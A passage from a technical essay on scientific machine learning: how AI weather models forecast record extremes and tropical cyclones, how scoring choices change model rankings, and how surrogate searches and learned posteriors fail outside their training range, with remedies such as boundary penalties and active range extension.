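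The main objection is that the choice then comes from the assumption and not from the data. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If two causes $x_1$ and $x_2$ produce the same measurement, so that $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$, the likelihoods cancel and

$$\frac{p(x_1 \mid y)}{p(x_2 \mid y)} = \frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}$$

Whatever odds the prior gave the two causes, the posterior gives the same odds, however often one repeats the measurement.

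A prior can also come from data, as when a diffusion model learns one from examples. If 70% of past causes were positive, odds of 70 to 30 are a reasonable forecast for the next case, provided it comes from the same population as the examples. But engineers often produce the examples by choosing which cases to simulate, and then the 70% reflects their choices and may not match how often positive causes occur in the world.

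The objection matters much less in design than in problems where only one solution is true, such as inferring the properties of the rock around a carbon dioxide store. An engineer who wants a film with a certain spectrum can use any film that has it, and can reasonably choose among them with a penalty on thickness or cost.

In that case a different kind of measurement helps more than a better prior, just as the shape of the crater's rim helped to distinguish metals with the same force-depth curve. Suppose a second instrument reports the sign of $x$ and is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Three readings of "positive" would raise the probability that $x$ is 0.5 from 50% to 99.9%, while a million more readings of $y$ would leave it at 50%.

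## Weather records as a disputed test of extrapolation

Weather forecasting has both of the difficulties described so far. Today's measurements are compatible with many versions of next week's weather, so a model trained on squared error learns to forecast their average, just as a network trained to recover $x$ from $x^2$ learns to answer 0. The weather also keeps setting records outside the range of the historical data. Both problems make forecasts of extremes too mild, so they are easy to confuse. In 2026, researchers disagreed about which one explains why AI models underestimate extreme weather.

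Neural weather models take the current state of the global atmosphere and predict its state some hours later, usually 6 to 24. For a longer forecast, the network repeats the step. Most of these models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. They are usually compared with the forecasting system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere. The best networks now match or beat that system's average scores with far less computation.

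### Cyclones removed from the training data

The clearest evidence that these networks fail to extrapolate comes from a controlled experiment. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained the network FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 after removing the strong tropical cyclones. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at sea level, so they deleted every global snapshot in which this pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. They made a comparison set of the same size by deleting snapshots at random while keeping all the strong cyclones. They trained five copies of the network on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressures fell below 970 hectopascals.

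The copies trained on the full data or on the randomly reduced data forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. In the copies trained without strong cyclones, storms strengthened normally until their pressure approached 988 hPa, then strengthened much more slowly and barely got below 980 hPa. If a forecast started from a storm stronger than that, these copies predicted that it would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour in one day in 2023, but every forecast from these copies kept its pressure above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a Category 3 storm and had no warning that the forecast was unreliable.

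Averaging may explain why even the copies trained on the full data made the storms too weak, but it cannot explain the difference between the copies, because they all had the same design and training procedure. The usual scores would not have revealed the failure, since all the copies were about equally accurate on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strong ones.

The reduced training set still contained many storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but they were outside the tropics and did not help. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat released by condensing water, and their winds strengthen as the pressure falls. Storms at higher latitudes work differently and can have very low pressure with light winds. The training set therefore included these low pressures, but not in the combinations with other variables that occur in tropical cyclones.

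Strong cyclones in one ocean basin helped the network forecast those in another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the network predicted that every test storm in that basin would strengthen, many to pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as with the full data. Forecasts for the other ten were worse, possibly because the network had fewer strong storms to learn from.

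The team also checked a basic law that relates wind to pressure in a cyclone. Near the storm's centre, the forecasts violated it about equally whether or not the training data included strong cyclones, so this defect probably did not cause the failure of the network trained without them. The team tested only one network, an early one that takes relatively little computing power to train. They expect the result to apply to newer models that learn in a similar way, but have not tested this.

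### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested existing models on real weather records. For each land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Anything beyond these values in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can produce thousands of records because each cell is counted separately at each time.

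Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models that each produce a single forecast, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. In 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all weather, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records, and when a record occurred, their forecasts were usually too mild. Their error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

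Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to extrapolate, with a soft cap on forecasts near the most extreme local value in the training data. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang calls the cap an "implicit ceiling" that models based on the laws of physics do not have. If this interpretation is right, the networks behave somewhat like decision trees.

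### The forecaster's dilemma

Tests like this can reward bad forecasts. If people judge forecasters only on days when a disaster happened, the best strategy is to predict a disaster every day, because nobody counts the false alarms. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) named the problem and argued that scoring only extreme outcomes is bound to discredit skilful forecasts when the outcome is hard to predict.

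In October 2026, two groups applied this argument to the AI models. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even a perfect forecast of the mean will fall short on days selected for being extreme, and that the shortfall can grow with the margin of the record. For example, let a day's temperature, in degrees above normal, be $Y = m + e$. Here $m$ is the part that today's data can predict, with a variance of 12, and $e$ is the unpredictable part, with a variance of 4. A perfect mean forecast is $m$. If both parts follow bell curves, the average forecast for days that turn out to be $y$ degrees above normal is

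$$\mathbb{E}[m \mid Y = y] = \frac{12}{12 + 4}\, y = 0.75\, y$$

Suppose the old record is 12 degrees above normal. On days when the temperature just reaches that record, the forecast averages 9, which is 3 degrees too low. On days when it reaches 16, the forecast averages 12, which is 4 degrees too low. The shortfall grows linearly with the temperature, even though the forecast has no ceiling. The forecast is still unbiased in the ordinary sense, since the temperature averages 9 on days with a forecast of 9. However, the forecast exceeds the old record only about a fifth as often as the temperature does. Therefore, a model's failure to extrapolate can't be established just by showing that its forecasts are too mild, that it predicts too few records, and that its error grows with the margin by which the record is broken.

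The other group, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, adds that HRES is a different kind of forecast. It is a single simulation of one possible future, so it does not smooth out extremes, and they argue that judging only the records favours it. This is right for the number of records, because a realistic simulation reaches extremes about as often as the weather does. But it does not explain why HRES had smaller errors. Let $X$ be a simulation drawn at random from the same range of possible outcomes as the real weather, and let $r$ be the old record. Given today's data, the random part of $X$ is independent of the random part of $Y$, so

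$$\mathbb{E}[(X - Y)^2 \mid Y > r] = \mathbb{E}[(m - Y)^2 \mid Y > r] + \sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the unpredictable part, 4 in the example. Even on record days alone, such a simulation has a larger squared error than the perfect mean. HRES had a smaller error than the AI models, so either the AI models were worse than a perfect mean or HRES had some other advantage.

HRES may have had another advantage. On days with record heat in 2022, its forecasts were above the average of ECMWF's own ensemble in more than 80% of cases, compared with about 50% expected if HRES were a random draw from the ensemble's distribution. HRES may have been closer to the measured records because it used a finer grid, or because the analyses used as the truth came from the same high-resolution system.

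Other evidence supports Zhang and colleagues' view. The gap between HRES and the AI models was widest at short lead times, when the future is least uncertain and averaging should matter least. To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, they also ran a comparison using only cases in which both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, and HRES was still more accurate.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

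One way to remove the effect of averaging is to test models that forecast a range of outcomes. Newer AI models do this by producing an ensemble of possible futures. Wessel and colleagues tested two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (an operational version of GenCast, a diffusion model), on heat over land in 2022. They compared both models with ECMWF's physics ensemble, raw and after a standard statistical correction fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. As before, a record was a value above the ERA5 maximum for 1979 to 2017. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if the record occurred, 0 if not).

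| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score over the raw physics ensemble, three days ahead | Records above every ensemble member, all lead times |
|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble, raw | – | 39–45% |
| Physics ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

On 19 July 2022, for instance, the temperature in London was higher than in any member of the physics ensemble, even in the forecast issued 12 hours earlier. The AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

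The share of records above every ensemble member is also calculated only from cases where a record occurred, so it would not be zero even for a perfect ensemble. The simple correction lowered the physics ensemble's share to about the same level as the AI models'. Most of its misses therefore came from a forecast range that was too narrow on the warm side, which is easy to correct. The Brier score is better evidence because it also counts false alarms, and the AI models still scored better on it than the corrected ensemble.

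Van Velthoven and colleagues asked whether the advantage lasts as records get more extreme. They measured a record's depth as the amount by which it exceeded the old record, divided by the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's maximum. Their main score, a version of CRPS, compares the forecast with the outcome only beyond a chosen threshold but includes every day, whether or not a record occurred. They tested four AI ensembles on the weather of 2022: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. The table gives the range of the AI ensembles' improvements over the raw physics ensemble.

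| Forecast | Threshold at the old record | Threshold two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days ahead | 18–34% | 55–62% |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | 2–10% | 26–46% |
| Cold, 2 days ahead | 34–41% | 20–42% |

The results for wind were weaker. Two days ahead, three of the models beat the physics ensemble by 16% to 19% at the old record, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, at the deepest threshold, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were both about 5% worse than the physics ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat the physics ensemble at every threshold and lead time.

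Most of the AI models' growing advantage for heat comes from days when no such record occurred, so it is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it looks. Two days ahead, the physics ensemble forecast the deepest heat records about eight times too often, and the AI models gained by raising fewer false alarms. On the deep heat records that did occur, three of the four AI models scored worse than the physics ensemble. There were only 28 of these cases, counted by grid cell and time, and some probably belonged to the same heatwave. The cold records are more convincing evidence. On 203 deep cases, WeatherNext 2 scored an average of 0.379 degrees, compared with 0.737 for the physics ensemble (lower is better).

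### Rankings that depend on the score

Zhang also took part in a reassessment, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It compared HRES with three AI models that each give a single forecast, using the same records, grid and test data from 2022. The table covers lead times from one to ten days. A false alarm is a forecast record that did not occur.

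| Model | Heat records missed | False alarms among heat records forecast | Wind records missed | False alarms among wind records forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

HRES forecast about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, while the AI models forecast 0.37 to 0.60 times as many. When Biegert and colleagues scored the forecasts only on records that occurred, HRES was generally the best for heat, cold and wind, as in the earlier study. When they used a squared error that also counts false alarms, Aurora was generally the best, and HRES was much worse than all three AI models at longer lead times.

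The first score ignores false alarms, and the second penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. A city deciding whether to evacuate might want misses penalised more heavily. Biegert and colleagues also separated how informative the forecasts were from how well their values matched the outcomes on average. The four models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, and most of the difference in their scores came from how well their values matched the outcomes.

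Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) had earlier tried to remove that component altogether. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, they replaced each single forecast with a distribution estimated from the outcomes that followed similar forecasts by the same model. After this step, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES in most settings, even for records. However, the method uses only the order of a model's forecasts, so the score would not change if a soft ceiling compressed the highest forecasts but kept them in the right order. The result is therefore good evidence that AI models can separate extreme days from less extreme ones, but it cannot rule out a ceiling on the forecast values.

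A test in a simulated climate found the same difference between predicting the order of extremes and predicting their size. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained a network on 100 years of output from a simplified climate model. The climate model needs so little computation that they could run it 50,000 times, so they knew how often each heatwave should occur. The network's simulations gave the wrong frequencies, even for heatwaves that should occur every few decades. But its forecasts were good enough to identify which runs of the climate model were heading towards extreme heat. By copying those runs and stopping others, the team estimated the frequency of heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years from ensembles of only 400 runs.

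### Where cyclones go and how strong they get

The newer AI models also forecast some aspects of tropical cyclones better than others. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. For the 41 storms in 2025 that the researchers could score, FGN (the network behind WeatherNext 2) gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than the physics ensemble did in about 90% of cases, and an operational version of GenCast did in 78%. Both also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately than the physics ensemble.

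Their peak winds were still too weak, mainly at short and medium lead times. Chalumeau and colleagues took the strongest wind in each ensemble member before averaging, so averaging over possible futures is not a good explanation. They chose storms that had become strong, which makes even a perfect ensemble look somewhat too weak. But the physics ensemble was subject to the same selection, and its average error in peak wind stayed below 10%.

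A third explanation is that ERA5, the main training data, underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. FGN and the operational GenCast were trained mainly on ERA5 and then briefly on ECMWF's operational analyses, which have stronger winds, but the range of storm strengths in their forecasts remained close to that of ERA5. A network that accurately reproduces data with underestimated winds will also underestimate winds in its forecasts, even for storms well inside its training range.

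### Whether a record is new to the model

A record tests extrapolation only if the model's training data contained nothing as extreme, and several of these studies do not guarantee this. Zhang and colleagues defined records by the years up to 2017, but the GraphCast model they tested on 2020 was trained on data up to 2019. Some of the 2020 records may therefore have been less extreme than values from 2018 or 2019 in its training data. They also tested an operational version of GraphCast on 2020, which its developers had adjusted using data from 2016 to 2021. This version did worse than HRES on the records even though they were in its training data, which suggests that averaging or some other cause besides extrapolation explains at least part of the result.

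Wessel and colleagues also used records up to 2017, but the WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2022 came from a model trained on data through 2021. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using records up to 2021, the same year the training data for WeatherNext 2 ends. The training data for three of their models ends earlier.

Which dataset counts as the truth matters at least as much. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analyses, but only 317,268 were in both. Their main results use the operational analyses. When judged against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for forecasts of records three days ahead. By contrast, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the physics ensemble in 2020 when judged against ERA5, but not against the operational analyses.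 Models seem to do best when judged against the kind of data they trained on.

Weather stations provide a more independent check, although both data sets use their readings. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen by 7% and 16%. The advantage for heat therefore seems real, but at 72 hours it is less than half as large as in the main results.

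Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the earlier comparison of single forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when scored against the operational analyses. For heat, the ranking also reversed in cases where both models had forecast a record. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors against either dataset. If the AI models differed from HRES only by averaging over possible outcomes, a single simulation should not outperform them this way. Either HRES contains better information about strong winds, or the AI forecasts are weaker than a perfect mean would be. The wind results are the best remaining evidence of a real weakness in the AI models, but they do not show whether the cause is extrapolation or training data that understate peak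 winds.

A record in one place may be ordinary weather elsewhere. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that a storm on 16 April 2024 brought up to 259.5 millimetres of rain to the country in 24 hours, and about a year and a half's worth to Dubai Airport. GraphCast predicted the rainfall well. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined forecasts by three AI models, including GraphCast, of this storm, which was about twice as extreme as anything in the region's training data. A model could succeed either by extrapolating from weaker storms in the same region or by applying what it had learned from similar storms elsewhere, which they call translocation.

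The cyclone experiment is evidence for translocation, because FourCastNet could use strong cyclones from another ocean but could not extrapolate from weaker ones. Translocation may also explain forecasts of many heat records. A temperature of 40 degrees was unprecedented in London in 2022, but global training data include many examples of such heat. These records may therefore be close to the training data in the network's learned representation, even though they are outside the local range. Good forecasts of local records are useful, but they are weak evidence that a model can forecast weather more extreme than any in its global training data. Removing strong cyclones from the training data of a probabilistic model would be a more direct test of extrapolation, because its ensemble members would not be averages and the researchers would know which storms were new.

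## Non-unique inverse problems outside the training range

The true cause in an inverse problem is unknown beforehand, so it may well lie outside the training range. People notice a wrong weather forecast within days, but they may never notice a wrong cause, because it can reproduce the measurement as well as the true one.

### Missing and false solutions

Suppose the training data for $y = x^2$ cover $x$ from $-1$ to 2. For a $y$ between 0 and 1, both solutions are in the training range. For a $y$ between 1 and 4, only the positive solution is in the range, and above 4 neither is.

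A network that returns a distribution of causes, such as a mixture density network, correctly returns 0.5 and $-0.5$ for $y = 0.25$. For $y = 2.25$, it returns 1.5 with near certainty and drops $-1.5$, because every training example with a similar $y$ has an $x$ near 1.5. The usual checks don't reveal the missing solution, because 2.25 is within the training range of $y$, which runs from 0 to 4, and putting 1.5 back through the forward model gives exactly 2.25. Ordinary regression even seems to improve here. If the training inputs are evenly spread, it predicts 0 for every $y$ below 1, because the two solutions average to 0, but it gives a correct solution for every $y$ between 1 and 4.

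A search through a surrogate has a different problem, which is that outside the training range it can return a false solution and miss a true one. ReLU networks continue in straight lines outside their data, so suppose the surrogate is exact inside the range and follows the tangents outside it. These are $-2x - 1$ on the left and $4x - 4$ on the right. For $y = 2.25$, the search can find the true solution 1.5, but it can also find $-1.625$, where the surrogate gives 2.25 and the true value is 2.64. It misses the other true solution, $-1.5$, because the surrogate gives 2 there.

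For $y = 9$, the search returns 3.25 and $-5$. The surrogate equals 9 at both points, but the true values are 10.56 and 25. The pair looks more credible than it is because the number of solutions and their signs are correct.

| Target $y$ | True solutions | In the training range | Solutions found with the surrogate | True $y$ at those points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 and $-0.5$ | Both | 0.5 and $-0.5$ | 0.25 and 0.25 |
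| 2.25 | 1.5 and $-1.5$ | Only 1.5 | 1.5 and $-1.625$ | 2.25 and 2.64 |
| 9 | 3 and $-3$ | Neither | 3.25 and $-5$ | 10.56 and 25 |

A user who compares each new measurement with those in the training data would suspect 9, which is more than twice the largest training measurement, but would have no reason to question 2.25.

### How a search finds the surrogate's errors

In ordinary prediction, the user chooses $x$ for reasons that have nothing to do with the surrogate's errors. A search chooses $x$ because of what the surrogate outputs there. If it finds a point where $\hat f(x) = y$, then

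$$y - f(x) = \hat f(x) - f(x)$$

The left side is the real misfit and the right side is the surrogate's error, so the real misfit is as large as that error even though the user sees a misfit of zero. This hardly matters inside the training range. Outside it, the surrogate is wrong almost everywhere, and the search can return a false solution if it finds a single point where the surrogate's error makes its prediction match the target.

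With more unknowns, the search has more room to find false solutions outside the training range. In the metamaterial task described earlier, which has eight unknowns, a box twice as wide as the training range in every direction has 256 times its volume. Ranking the candidates with the surrogate does not separate false solutions from true ones, because the surrogate scores both equally well.

Ren and colleagues found that their neural-adjoint search, which runs gradient descent on the input of a surrogate, frequently ended outside the training range. They added a boundary penalty for each unknown:

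$$\text{ReLU}\left(|x - \mu| - \tfrac{1}{2}R\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the training values and $R$ is the width of their range. The penalty is zero inside the range and grows in proportion to the distance outside it. On the projectile task, the average error of the best of 200 candidates was 4.78 without the penalty and $3.54 \times 10^{-6}$ with it. Choosing better starting points without the penalty reduced the error only to 1.39. On the robot arm, the penalty made little difference ($1.53 \times 10^{-6}$ without it and $8.87 \times 10^{-7}$ with it), so false solutions are not a serious problem in every task. The penalty also reduced the errors of tandem networks, which train an inverse network through a surrogate, by a factor of more than 300 on both tasks.

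In a small demonstration, the researchers fitted a network to the sine function between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ and searched for inputs that would give chosen outputs. In one training run, the network happened to stay near zero outside this range, and the search worked. A user who had seen only this run might have concluded that the search was safe. In a second run, the network continued in straight lines outside the range, and some of the search's solutions lay on those lines. Their error was at most about 0.1 according to the network, but the real re-simulation error was 0.7. Adding the penalty eliminated the solutions outside the range and reduced the error to 0.004, about the same as the network's approximation error.

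### What the penalty gives up

The penalty removes false solutions but does not recover the missing true ones. For $y = 2.25$, it removes $-1.625$ but does not recover $-1.5$. This suits an engineer who needs any design that works, but not a geologist who needs to know which of two underground structures is really there.

If no solution lies inside the range, the result depends on the strength of the penalty. For $y = 9$, a penalty with a weight of 1 moves the answer only from 3.25 to 3.22, because the squared misfit outweighs it. A weight above 40 keeps the search at $x = 2$, where the surrogate correctly gives 4. That answer is also wrong, but the misfit of 5 makes the error visible.

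The penalty also treats the training range as a box. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may work less well when the data have another shape. The strong metal with little hardening from the earlier example is inside the box, so it incurs no penalty, even though no training metal combines those two properties.

Han, Poorsolhjouy and Bahmani (2026), in *Neural Operator Representation of Granular Micromechanics-Based Failure Envelopes*, restrict their search to the training range. They infer four properties of the contacts between grains from the combinations of stress at which a material fails. After every step, the search moves any value outside the range back to the nearest point on its boundary. The researchers start their searches from ten training examples, because the surrogate's slopes can be unreliable elsewhere, and check the final answers with the original simulator. In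 one case the searches ended at visibly different properties, and the simulator confirmed that all of them produced nearly the same failure curve, so the ambiguity did not come from the surrogate. All the targets came from inside the training range, so the study does not show what would happen with a material outside it.

Physical laws can exclude further candidates. The network in *Neural operators solve inverse problems for constitutive model discovery* (Flaschel, Liu and Kuhl, 2026) can output only material laws that meet basic physical requirements. This excludes physically impossible laws that would fit the data about equally well, but the network can still output a law that is physically possible and wrong.

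### The training distribution as a prior

A network that learns a posterior from simulated examples takes its prior from them. If $p_{train}(x)$ is the distribution from which the researchers drew the causes, then a perfectly trained network returns

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, p_{train}(x)}{\int p(y \mid x')\, p_{train}(x')\, dx'}$$

Wherever $p_{train}$ is zero, the posterior is also zero, whatever the measurement. If the instrument noise has standard deviation 0.1, the network trained between $-1$ and 2 returns about $1.5 \pm 0.03$ for $y = 2.25$. If the true cause is $-1.5$, the error is a hundred times the stated uncertainty, and longer training or a larger network will not change it. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes its learned posterior as an approximation to the Bayes rule that the training simulator induces,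 valid only over that simulator's support.

Researchers often choose the distribution of simulated causes for convenience, without believing that real causes follow it. *Don't Cut Corners* (Tirapongprasert and Ho, 2026) calls this distribution the proposal prior and the scientist's belief about real causes the assumed prior. Weighting each training example by the ratio of the assumed prior to the proposal prior corrects for the difference. For example, if positive causes are twice as common in the simulations as they should be, their weight is halved relative to the others. But weighting cannot recover $-1.5$, because there are no training examples near it.

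Learned posteriors are also less accurate for causes just inside the edge of the training range. Tirapongprasert and Ho simulated two unknowns, each between $-1$ and 1, and added noise of standard deviation 1 to produce the measurements. They scored each learned posterior by training a classifier to tell its samples from those of the exact posterior. The score is the share of samples the classifier gets wrong, so 0.5 is perfect and 0 is the worst. For a true cause at (0.8, 0.8), the score was 0.268 when the assumed prior was a bell curve. When they spread the same number of simulations, 3,000, slightly past the edge, the score rose to between 0.418 and 0.441, depending on how the density tailed off.

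In a version with four unknowns, increasing the number of simulations inside the box from 500 to 10,000 barely helped, and neither did making the network eight times wider. Similarly, adding more materials without hydrogen did not help with the hydrogen compounds. When simulating past the edge, the share of simulations that fall outside the original box grows with the number of unknowns. With the tails used here, it is 59% for four unknowns, 83% for eight and 93% for twelve. At eight unknowns, accuracy in the middle of the box began to fall, and at twelve, simulating past the edge no longer gave an advantage.

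The effect also appeared in a standard cosmology problem, inferring four properties of the universe from how unevenly matter is distributed. In one test near the edge of the box, the best estimate of matter density was 0.376, slightly beyond the box's limit of 0.37. The network trained only inside the box scored 0.307, and those trained with tails scored between 0.419 and 0.458.

### A bad approximation and a wrong prior

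A learned posterior can fail because the network approximates the correct posterior badly, or because the correct posterior, given the prior, is misleading. In *Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems*, Blechschmidt, Ernst and colleagues (2026) studied the first kind of failure. Their network uses up to 256 noisy measurements to infer how easily something diffuses at each point along a line. They tested it by treating its samples as proposals and using the true forward model to accept or reject each one, so a perfect network would have every proposal accepted.

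They tried four profiles. After several improvements, the network's acceptance rate was between 40% and 52% for three of them, but only 4.65% for a simple sine wave. The sine wave's measurements were unusual: only 0.12% of the two million training examples had measurements farther from the average. Another profile, made of flat steps, was just as unlike the training profiles, but its measurements were ordinary and its acceptance rate was the highest of the four. The acceptance rate therefore depended on how unfamiliar the measurements were, and an unfamiliar profile did not lower it by itself. The improvements had raised the acceptance rate by 9 to 40 percentage points for the other profiles but by at most 4 for the sine wave, which suggests that the network lacked training examples rather than capacity.

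Plots of the original network's average profile and 95% band would not have shown the problem, because both looked the same as those from a long random-walk calculation, even though the network's acceptance rate for the sine was below 1%.

The accept-or-reject step also corrects the approximation, but it requires running the forward model for every proposal. For the sine, it accepted only 4.65% of proposals, yet a million proposals were equivalent to about 1,900 independent samples, somewhat more than a well-tuned random walk produced in a million steps. However, the corrected samples still follow the posterior under the same prior. The prior here was a bell curve, which gives every profile some probability. If the prior were zero below $-1$, the corrected sampler would converge just as reliably on the solution at 1.5 but never find the one at $-1.5$.

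### The circle experiment

If the range is too small, the obvious remedy is to enlarge it, but someone first has to notice. Xu, Sato and Li (2026), in *Active Diffusion-Based Inference for Ill-Posed Inverse Problems under Incomplete Priors*, propose a method that does both. Their test problem is to find two numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$ from the sum of their squares:

$$z = u_1^2 + u_2^2$$

The solutions for a given $z$ form a circle of radius $\sqrt{z}$. The researchers trained four diffusion models, with different random starting weights, on 50,000 points inside a circle of radius 2. They compared the models' samples by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one model's samples would have to move to match another's. For $z = 4$, the largest value in the training range, all four models returned points around the correct circle, and the average distance between models was 0.12. For $z =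 25$, whose solutions lie on a circle of radius 5, each model scattered its samples differently, and the average distance was 3.00.

The method uses such warnings to extend the training range in four steps:

1. Guess a range for the unknowns, simulate measurements for causes within it, and train the model.
2. Draw samples of possible causes for the real measurement and calculate how widely they spread.
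3. If the spread is above a chosen threshold, enlarge the range to include the samples, run the simulator in the new region, and continue training on the larger data set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the spread falls below the threshold.

A more robust version uses disagreement between several models instead of the spread. After the loop had run for $z = 25$, all four models returned points near the correct circle, and the distance between them fell to 0.19.

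Wrong proposals can still be useful. In the running example, the surrogate proposed 3.25 and $-5$ for $y = 9$. Simulating causes across this wider range produces correct training examples on both sides of 3 and $-3$, so a retrained model can find both solutions. One round is enough because $x^2$ grows faster than its tangents, which makes the proposals overshoot. For a function that levels off, the proposals would fall short and the loop would need more rounds.

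The loop also works with other kinds of model. The table gives the average distance of the samples from the correct circle.

| Model | $z = 4$ | $z = 25$, original range | $z = 25$, after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture density network | 0.067 | 2.497 | 0.082 |
| Invertible network | 0.003 | 1.679 | 0.025 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.045 | 107.243 | 0.079 |
| Diffusion model | 0.015 | 1.279 | 0.032 |

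All four failed outside the range and recovered after new simulations, so the new data mattered far more than the type of model.

### Quarks and the cost of simulation

Xu and colleagues also applied the loop to a simplified problem from nuclear physics. Physicists fire particles at protons and neutrons and infer from the debris how the quarks inside share the momentum. The model uses the curve $N s^a (1-s)^b$ for each of two kinds of quark, where $s$ is the share of momentum. Each curve has its own $N$, $a$ and $b$, so there are six unknowns. The team chose true values that all lay outside the initial range.

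| Unknown | Initial range | True value | Estimate after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$, up quarks | 0 to 1 | 2.0 | 1.92 |
| $a$, up quarks | $-1$ to 0 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| $b$, up quarks | 0 to 1 | $-0.5$ | $-0.53$ |
| $N$, down quarks | 0 to 1 | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| $a$, down quarks | 0 to 1 | $-0.4$ | $-0.42$ |
| $b$, down quarks | 0 to 1 | 1.8 | 1.80 |

This recovery is impressive, but the stated uncertainties of about 0.03 to 0.05 look slightly too small, since the errors in the two values of $N$ are 0.08 and 0.09.

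Before the loop, the disagreement between models was a weaker warning than in the circle problem. The standard deviation of the four models' average estimates was 0.04 to 0.18, depending on the unknown, while the true values were 0.4 to 1.0 outside the training range. A single model's estimated uncertainty inside the range was 0.03 to 0.06. A user with a badly chosen threshold could have missed the disagreement in some of the unknowns.

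The loop needs a simulator that can run on demand and stays accurate outside the original range, so it cannot extend a historical record that has no simulator. A learned surrogate is unsuitable because its errors outside that range are the reason for the loop. In the quark problem, simulating one batch of 64 examples took about 2.6 seconds, nearly 90 times as long as the training step that used it. That is practical, but with a six-hour simulation of a metal indentation, each round of the loop could take weeks.

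### Whether uncertainty must grow outside the range

The first version of the loop relies on the claim by Xu and colleagues that if the training range excludes the true cause, the learned posterior "necessarily exhibits inflated uncertainty". Later in the same paper, they acknowledge that a diffusion model outside its range may occasionally be overconfident and return a narrow posterior, so they recommend an ensemble. The claim therefore cannot hold in general, and exact calculation shows that it does not follow from Bayes' rule either.

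With the same prior, which spreads $x$ evenly between $-1$ and 2, and the same noise of 0.1, no permitted cause fits a measurement of 9. The misfit is smallest at $x = 2$ and grows steeply away from it, so the exact posterior is a thin spike against that edge. Its standard deviation is about 0.0005, compared with 0.03 for $y = 2.25$, so moving the true cause outside the range has made the posterior more than sixty times narrower. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) recounts a known result that agrees with this, namely that random-walk sampling under a wrong model settles on the parameter value that brings the model closest to the truth. A network may behave differently, because it was never trained on a measurement like 9 and has to extrapolate. Bayes' rule does not determine whether the network's uncertainty will rise or fall.

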